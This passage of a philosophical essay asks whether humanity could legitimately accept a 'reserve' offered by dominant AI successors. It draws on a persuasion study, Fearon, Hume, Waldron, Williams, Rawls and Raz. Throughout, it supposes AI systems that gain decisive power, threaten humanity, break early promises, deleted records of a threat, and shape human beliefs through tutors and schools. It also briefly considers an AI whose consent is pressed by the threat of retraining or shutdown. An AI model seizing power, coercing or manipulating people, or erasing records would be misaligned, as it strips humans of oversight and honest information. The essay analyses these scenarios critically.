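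*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 people in Britain, on how well AI systems can already change people's minds. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues. The researchers used control groups to separate the effect of persuasion from ordinary drift in opinion.

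Talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a short message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and telling it which strategy to use increased it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence, or what looked like them, worked best. A version built to be as persuasive as possible moved people by an average of 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1. About 30 percent of its factual claims were inaccurate. More than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

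The most worrying finding for a reserve offer is that the methods that made the model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. People changed their minds because the model seemed to know a lot. After months of talking to the successors, a human assembly might be confident in a wrong conclusion and able to give many reasons for it.

But the experiment tested short conversations about ordinary politics, with models that are now outdated. It measured opinions, which people can change without consequence, so a 15.9-point shift doesn't mean that 15.9 percent of voters would switch sides in a binding referendum. The participants usually had no opposing adviser and no time to consult anyone they trusted. Some may also have changed their minds for good reasons rather than because they were manipulated. The study doesn't show that a much more capable AI could talk humanity into anything,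 but it gives no reason to rule that out.

One precaution would be to let the successors submit written terms but not discuss them with voters. By the experiment's figures, that would remove less than a third of GPT-4o's persuasive effect. It would also stop people from asking the questions they would need to ask to understand the offer.

### Agreeing before the power shifts

This suggests that humans should negotiate early. While they still control the power stations, the data centres and the training of new models, they can refuse an offer without fearing for their lives. They could insist on their own drafts, take years over them and change their representatives. An agreement made then would avoid most kinds of duress.

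People negotiating early would also know little about what the successors would be like, what the galaxies were good for, and which promises would matter. Later they could learn more, perhaps with the successors' help, but by then they would have less freedom to refuse. That may make it hard to meet the UN standard, which requires consent to be both free and informed.

The successors might have no reason to keep an early bargain once they no longer had to. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) shows how this problem can prevent an agreement that would benefit both sides. Suppose humans and AIs divide one unit of resources each year, and each side values next year's share at 95 percent of this year's, so that receiving one unit every year is worth 20 units today. By spending one unit now to stop the AIs from becoming dominant, humans could expect to hold 90 percent of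 the resources from then on, which is worth 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 units today. If they wait, the AIs can at most give them everything this year, and after the shift humans can expect to keep only one percent, which is worth 1 + 0.01 × 19 = 1.19 units in total.

In this invented example, nothing the AIs can hand over this year comes close to closing the gap. Only a promise about later years could close it, and the AIs would be able to break that promise. Both sides might therefore prefer a generous permanent reserve to a conflict and still fail to agree on it. In Fearon's account, the same problem can lead a declining state to fight a preventive war it would rather avoid.

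The other party may not exist yet. Humans could sign with today's AI systems or the companies that build them, but the successors might be later systems with different values. Those systems could argue that no earlier model had the authority to bind them, and the Cherokee petition shows how strong that argument can be. Humans who object to giving away their descendants' claims would have a weak case for insisting that one model's signature binds every later model.

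Humans could also be the ones applying duress. An AI might agree to a human reserve because its developers would otherwise retrain it or shut it down. If that penalty were illegitimate, the AI's consent would be no better than humanity's in the threat version. One can reply that developers are entitled to shut down a dangerous system, as a customer is entitled to stop going to a nightclub, but whether they are depends on what AI systems have a claim to. So even an early agreement needs a refusal baseline for the AI.

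Humans could try to build successors that want to leave them a reserve, instead of bargaining for one. If they succeeded, the reserve would be more secure than any agreement could make it, but the successors would maintain it because of how humans had built them, not because of any earlier consent.

Some of the work doesn't need a second party. Governments could agree among themselves now on who may negotiate for humanity, what share of people must approve, which claims nobody may sign away, and how long voters must have to consider an offer. The Sioux did something like this in 1868 when they secured the three-fourths rule. The rule didn't stop Congress from taking the Black Hills, but because of it, nobody today can plausibly say the Sioux sold them.

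## Whether later acceptance can repair a coerced beginning

Even if nobody takes these precautions, and the reserve begins with a threat and an agreement that no one had authority to sign, most of its inhabitants may think it legitimate a century later. People think the same of their own countries, few of which had better beginnings. Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that such governments can be legitimate, but not because their subjects have consented to them.

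### Carried aboard asleep

Hume grants that the earliest communities probably formed by consent, because people are too nearly equal in strength for one to subdue a multitude. But conquests and revolutions wiped out those agreements long ago, and almost every government on record began in usurpation, conquest or both. Even in the English revolution of 1688, which believers in consent admired, he reckons a majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million.

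Hume rejects the reply that people consent tacitly by staying. He argues that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving. We might as well say that a man on a ship freely accepts the captain's rule, "though he was carried on board while asleep" and would drown if he jumped off. Hume adds that staying can express consent only if people think allegiance is their choice, and most people think they owe it by birth.

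Anyone born in a reserve would be in the sleeper's position, because the nearest star is four light years away and the successors would own it. Hume's best example of tacit consent is a foreigner who moves to a country already knowing its laws. People who chose to move to a galaxy without AGI would fit that description, but their children wouldn't.

A century without unrest wouldn't show that people had agreed. Hume describes how a usurper can rule a population a hundred times larger than his party by keeping people from finding out how many others want him gone. If the successors ran the reserve's communications, most residents could oppose the agreement without knowing they were in the majority.

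Hume thinks we should obey governments anyway, because society can't survive without magistrates, and magistrates can do nothing if people ignore them. We have to keep promises for the same kind of reason, since commerce would be impossible if nobody did. So deriving the duty to obey from a promise is pointless, because the duty to keep the promise would itself rest on the needs of society, which justify obedience directly.

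Time helps to settle whom we should obey. People submit to a conqueror out of fear, get used to his family, and eventually regard his heirs as their rightful rulers. They then consent because they think the heirs already have a title to rule, so their consent didn't create that title. Hume says much the same about property. Every piece of land has been acquired through fraud or injustice at some point, and nobody's holdings would be safe if we inquired too closely.

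This gives people born in a reserve a good reason to obey whoever runs its courts, but it gives much less support to the successors. Society needs some government, but it doesn't need an outsider to hold four billion galaxies. If human officials can keep order in the Solar System, Hume's argument supports those officials. It supports the successors only where order depends on them, for example in keeping to a boundary that both sides know. The argument would also work just as well if nobody had signed anything.

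Hume doesn't say very precisely what time changes. Time might change the circumstances so that undoing the original wrong would be unjust. The people living under the arrangement might come to accept it. Or a truce that both sides kept out of self-interest might become something they support on principle.

### When the waterholes dry up

Jeremy Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, imagines several groups living on a plain, each with its own waterhole. Out of greed, group F forces its way into group G's waterhole and refuses to share its own. This is unjust. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except G's. F now has a right to share it, because G can't justly keep thirsty people away from the only water. Waldron says the change has superseded the injustice. F may still owe G compensation for the invasion, but F's presence at the waterhole is no longer a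 continuing wrong.

F can have this right even if its own wrongdoing created its need. Suppose F's members could have reached other waterholes in the west if they had stayed at home, but their small children would now die on the way. The children have done nothing wrong, so G has to share, at least until F can practicably move.

Waldron first applied the idea to New Zealand, which has about twenty times as many people as in 1840, and where the settlers' descendants have no other country to go back to. He contrasts this with the Israeli settlements in the Occupied Territories, which are all within a day's walk of a state that would take the settlers in. The passage of time alone doesn't supersede an injustice, and some changes make it worse. Patton argues in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron has shown only that supersession can happen in limited circumstances.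 Patton also argues that the colonisation of Australia doesn't clearly meet them.

After ten million years, other galaxies might contain huge numbers of successors who had never lived anywhere else. Evicting them to satisfy an old human claim would be as wrong as expelling most New Zealanders. But Waldron's argument would protect only what they needed, so it would give them no reason to keep a thousand unused galaxies if they could hand them over without making anyone homeless.

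The argument can also favour humans. In the simplest version of the example, no group invades another, and G still has to share its fairly acquired waterhole after the drought. So even if humanity had freely agreed to keep only the Solar System, its descendants might be entitled to more if their home could no longer support them. The Sun will probably become bright enough to boil away the Earth's oceans in roughly a billion years.

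Attachments change over time, as needs do. Waldron thinks that people who have lost something gradually build their lives around other things, while those who hold it come to depend on it. Humans never had much attachment to distant galaxies, so his argument gives them little reason to demand those galaxies back. But after a century of living in cities on Mars, they would have a claim to Mars that would hold even if the treaty turned out to be void.

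The most common objection to Waldron is that his view rewards wrongdoers who hold out long enough. He replies that the possibility of supersession never justifies starting an injustice or leaving one in place. While an occupation is unjust, people should stop it, and the prospect that it will become legitimate is a reason to hurry. But once circumstances have changed, he argues, we can't deny justice to the people now living there just to discourage future invaders. He compares that to hanging an innocent man to deter criminals.

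The comparison is convincing where innocent people would lose their homes. The advice to act early is less useful for a reserve, because nobody could make the successors stop. They could also create the new circumstances much faster than human settlers can. Settlers take generations to fill a country, but AI systems could fill a planet with copies of themselves as fast as they could build the hardware, and then point to the copies' needs.

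One way to reduce this incentive is to separate giving something back from making up for taking it. *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* argues that changed circumstances can defeat a claim to get land back without defeating a claim to reparation. *Supersession-Proof Reparations* also defends redress against Waldron's thesis, by basing it on the wrong itself rather than the resulting injury. The successors could then keep the galaxies they lived in but owe humanity something else of value, such as galaxies they hadn't yet settled.

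### Treaties that outlive their circumstances

A treaty might seem to prevent this kind of change, since promises are meant to settle matters in advance. In *The Half-Life of Treaties* (2006), Waldron asks whether treaties can also be superseded. He quotes John Stuart Mill's 1870 remark that "No treaty is fit to be perpetual". Mill thought that nations couldn't rightfully bind themselves for longer than they could foresee, and should make treaties only for limited periods.

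International law allows for this in a narrow doctrine called *rebus sic stantibus*, or "while things stand thus". Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a state may withdraw from a treaty after a fundamental change in circumstances that it didn't foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the state's consent, and the change must radically transform what it still has to do under the treaty. A state can't use the doctrine if the change resulted from its own breach or if the treaty establishes a boundary.

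Waldron's favourite example is the capitulations, the privileges under which foreigners in the Ottoman Empire answered largely to their own authorities. They went back to a treaty of 1535 between Suleyman the Magnificent and the king of France. Suleyman was one of the most powerful rulers in the world, so granting them did him little harm. By the twentieth century, the empire was weak and the privileges made it hard to govern. Turkey repudiated them in 1914, and in 1923 the foreign powers agreed to phase them out. A concession that is harmless when granted can therefore become a burden later, even if its terms stay the same.

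Waldron suggests, as a thought experiment, that something similar has happened to the Treaty of Waitangi. Many Māori no longer look to their tribes for welfare or protection, and the modern state has taken on so many responsibilities that the treaty's guarantee of chiefly authority may now mean very little. Bennett and Roughan, in *Rebus Sic Stantibus and the Treaty of Waitangi*, reply that he misreads what international law implies about such treaties. They draw on American practice, Māori law and custom, and political philosophy to argue that the treaty is still relevant.

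It also matters who caused the change. In *Beyond Multiculturalism*, Woons objects to states that weaken Indigenous communities and then deny them self-government because they are weak. In such cases, he writes, "Colonialism becomes its own reward." Similarly, a human assembly might hand more and more of its work to AI administrators until the successors could say that it no longer governed anyone and that their promise to respect its authority had lapsed.

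The exception for boundaries would help humans here, because successors who followed it couldn't cite changed circumstances as a reason to move the boundary from the edge of the Solar System. But humans couldn't cite changed circumstances to ask for more room, either. They might have more success using that argument against other clauses, such as a ban on building AI, if the AI no longer posed any danger.

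Courts don't always treat the passage of time consistently. Turtle Talk's *Article on the Treaty of Waitangi* compares Waldron's argument with *Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005). In that case, the US Supreme Court refused to let the Oneida revive their sovereignty over former reservation land they had bought back, partly because they had waited so long and the area had changed so much. Fifteen years later, in *McGirt*, the Court held that a century of settlement hadn't ended the Creek reservation. Humans who relied on the passage of time, or feared it, would have trouble predicting how a court would rule.

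### Acceptance that power produces

Waldron's argument doesn't require anyone to accept the new arrangement, but the British philosopher Bernard Williams thought acceptance was essential. Williams held that a state's first task is to provide order and safety, though Sleat explains that he considered this necessary but not sufficient. He thought the state must also justify its power to each of its subjects, a requirement he called the basic legitimation demand. *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2013) reports his view that if some people are simply in the power of others who treat them much worse, nobody can give them a reason not to rebel.

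Williams also saw that people "can be drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise", so he added that acceptance doesn't count if the power it is supposed to justify produced it. This casts doubt on the process Hume described. If people think long possession gives a conqueror's heirs a title, they may think so only because the heirs have had a long time to accustom them to the idea.

In a reserve, the successors might write the textbooks, run the search engines and supply the tutors that children talk to every day. By the hundredth year, nearly everyone might believe that humanity never had any claim to the galaxies and that the founders signed gladly. In the British experiments on AI persuasion, short conversations had lasting effects, and these children would have had thousands of long conversations with their tutors.

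But every state teaches children to think well of it, so if any official influence on people's beliefs disqualified their acceptance, no government would be legitimate. Aytac (2022) raises a different difficulty in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, arguing that Williams's principle about acceptance is in tension with his aim of deriving political norms from the practice of politics.

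Elsewhere Williams suggested a more usable test, to ask whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. Someone who learned at a government school that seven times eight is fifty-six can find out everything about the school and still believe it. But if she also learned there that the founders signed gladly, she might well stop believing that when she discovers that the successors deleted the records of the threat.

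Humans could run part of this test themselves. They might assign children by lottery to schools the successors ran or to schools with human teachers and an archive the successors couldn't edit. If 90 percent of the first group grew up to accept the reserve and only 50 percent of the second did, the difference in schooling would have caused the gap. This wouldn't show which group was right, because human teachers can indoctrinate children too. A small gap would be reassuring, but only if the successors weren't influencing both groups in some other way.

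Williams thought the standard of justification depended on history, which creates a longer-term problem. Woons quotes his view that "now and around here" only a liberal justification of power will do, partly because we now see that older ones were false. Successors who influenced human thought for a thousand years could change what people counted as an acceptable justification, as well as whether they accepted the one they were given.

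### From truce to principle

People can come to support an arrangement without anyone manipulating them. Rawls's example is religious toleration in Europe. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that rulers should uphold the true faith, and they tolerated each other only where neither side could win. But most of their descendants eventually came to believe in toleration.

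Rawls explains the change by pointing out that most people's religious and moral views don't dictate one exact set of political institutions, so people can live under toleration for years without noticing any conflict with their faith. During that time they see that politics is less dangerous when nobody can use it to suppress a rival church, and they learn to compromise and trust each other. If they later notice a conflict, they may adjust their doctrine rather than give up toleration. They now support toleration on principle, and would continue to support it even if their own side became dominant.

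The successors would be strong enough from the start to take the Solar System without loss. If they left it alone for centuries, they would be doing so for some reason other than a balance of power. Humans would never have such an advantage over the successors. They might sincerely support the reserve, or they might be waiting for an opportunity that never comes, and even they would find it hard to know which.

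So the stronger side can come to support a settlement on principle without rough equality. But in Rawls's example, equality made both sides negotiate and gave each a reason to offer arguments that the other could accept. Catholics and Protestants also lived in the same towns and did business together. If humans and successors kept out of each other's territory, they would have few such chances to build trust. A joint court for boundary disputes might help, provided humans sometimes won.

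It also matters which principles people come to accept. Rawls had in mind principles that treat citizens as free and equal. Suppose people in the reserve sincerely came to believe that less intelligent beings deserve only what more intelligent ones choose to leave them. They would support the reserve on principle, but in the way that someone at the bottom of a caste system might support the castes.

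### Authority that nobody agreed to

Joseph Raz thought that authority often doesn't depend on consent. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by relying on your own judgement. If the successors could track every object in the Solar System, a human pilot would be much less likely to kill anyone by following their traffic instructions than by plotting her own course. On Raz's account, she should then obey them, whether or not her ancestors signed a treaty.

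This kind of authority covers only the matters on which the successors know better. Raz also accepted that on some questions it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to get the right answer, and whether to live in a reserve is plausibly one of them. Giving excellent instructions also doesn't confer ownership. An accountant whose advice is always right doesn't come to own her client's house. Humans would owe gratitude to successors who kept them safe and healthy for a thousand years, but they would not owe them the galaxies.

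Other philosophers appeal to the fairness of an arrangement. Waldron thinks that everyone has a natural duty to help establish just institutions. Following Immanuel Kant, he also argues that people who cannot avoid living side by side must share the resources around them justly, even if some are there because of a past injustice. If the terms of the reserve were fair, humans might have a duty to respect them even if they had never agreed to them.

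In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), the philosopher A. John Simmons argues that showing a state is good to have does not show that it has a right to rule particular people. In earlier work, he imagined an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers that treats its members justly and then demands dues from a philosopher who never joined. He holds that the philosopher owes nothing, however good the institute is. Simmons thinks that states generally need each person's actual consent to have the right to rule them, and he accepts that hardly any state has such consent.

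Most people find that conclusion too extreme, and Kant's idea explains why. Neighbours who share roads and rivers need common rules, and they can't wait for everyone to join. This argument works well for a human government inside the reserve but poorly for successors who live a thousand light years away and could leave its inhabitants alone. The two groups would need common rules only for the boundary and any space both might want to use. A fair division of that space could bind humans who had never accepted it, but somebody would have to show that about one part in 4 × 10²⁰ was a fair share.

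### A vote in the hundredth year

Suppose the reserve began with the threat version of the offer, but the successors withdrew the threat long ago. In the hundredth year, they ask the reserve's ten billion adults whether they accept the arrangement, and 92 percent say yes.

If a majority for "no" would have changed nothing, a majority for "yes" is evidence that the reserve is probably stable, but it is little evidence that the reserve is legitimate, because people who love the arrangement and people who see no point in complaining would have voted the same way. Enoch's contrastive view of consent implies that the voters have at most accepted living in the reserve with good grace rather than resentfully.

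Being able to refuse doesn't make acceptance free if the consequences of refusing are bad enough. Woons describes the vote in which 61 percent of the Nisga'a backed their agreement with Canada and British Columbia. They could have rejected it and gone back to negotiating or to court, but they had already negotiated for more than two decades, and they would have had to keep living under the conditions they wanted to escape. He thinks many of them probably voted for it to get some immediate relief rather than because they found the terms fair.

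Now suppose the successors offer a real option to refuse. If "no" wins, they go on defending and supplying the Solar System, and their probes stop. The two sides have thirty years to negotiate, and if the talks fail, humanity gets a much larger share under a formula the successors published before the vote. Humans pick their own delegates and advisers for the talks. *Negotiating Our Interdependence* (Luoma, 2023) sets similar conditions for treaties between settlers and Indigenous peoples, including legitimate representatives, negotiations free of domination, and room for citizens to contest what their representatives do.

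Since a radio signal can overtake the probes, the successors could still make this offer after a century. If a probe left on the first day at 99 percent of the speed of light, a signal sent straight after the vote would reach it *t* years after launch, when

0.99*t* = *t* − 100, so *t* = 10,000 years.

The probe would then be 9,900 light years away, less than half a percent of the distance to Andromeda. No successors would have settled another galaxy yet, so nobody there would have needs that could supersede humanity's claims. In the three-millionth year, it would be much harder to promise that refusal could still change things.

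Suppose that with this option, support falls from 92 percent to 60, a drop of 3.2 billion people. Not all of them were merely resigned the first time. Some may be happy in the reserve and vote "no" because they expect better terms. The six billion who still say yes have turned down a real alternative, so their consent is much more likely to be valid, unless the successors' schools and tutors led them to give it.

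The size of the share voters would get if talks failed matters a great deal. Nobody knows what humanity was entitled to before the first agreement, and if the promised share is smaller than that, voters are again choosing between two options that both give them less than they had a right to. The successors could avoid this problem by promising a share at least as large as any that humanity could plausibly claim. That might require them to risk giving up a lot, but if they promised half the reachable galaxies and voters chose the Solar System instead, the voters would have chosen to accept less than they were owed under almost any theory.

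Even a vote like this wouldn't make the original agreement valid. When the UN's International Law Commission was drafting the rule on coerced treaties in 1966, it decided that a state which had escaped coercion should be able to choose, from a position of full legal equality, whether to keep the treaty. If the state kept the old terms, it would in effect be making a new treaty. In the same way, the six billion would be making a new agreement in the hundredth year. They could release the successors from future duties to them, but they couldn't forgive the original threat on behalf of people who had since died, and the successors might still owe compensation for the century in between.

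The four billion who voted no would have the same complaints about majority rule as any outvoted minority, and the next generation wouldn't have voted at all. If Mill was right that treaties should last only for limited periods, the new agreement should set a date for the next vote, and the successors should ensure that refusal is as real an option then as it was the first time. Keeping that option real would become harder as their probes got closer to Andromeda.
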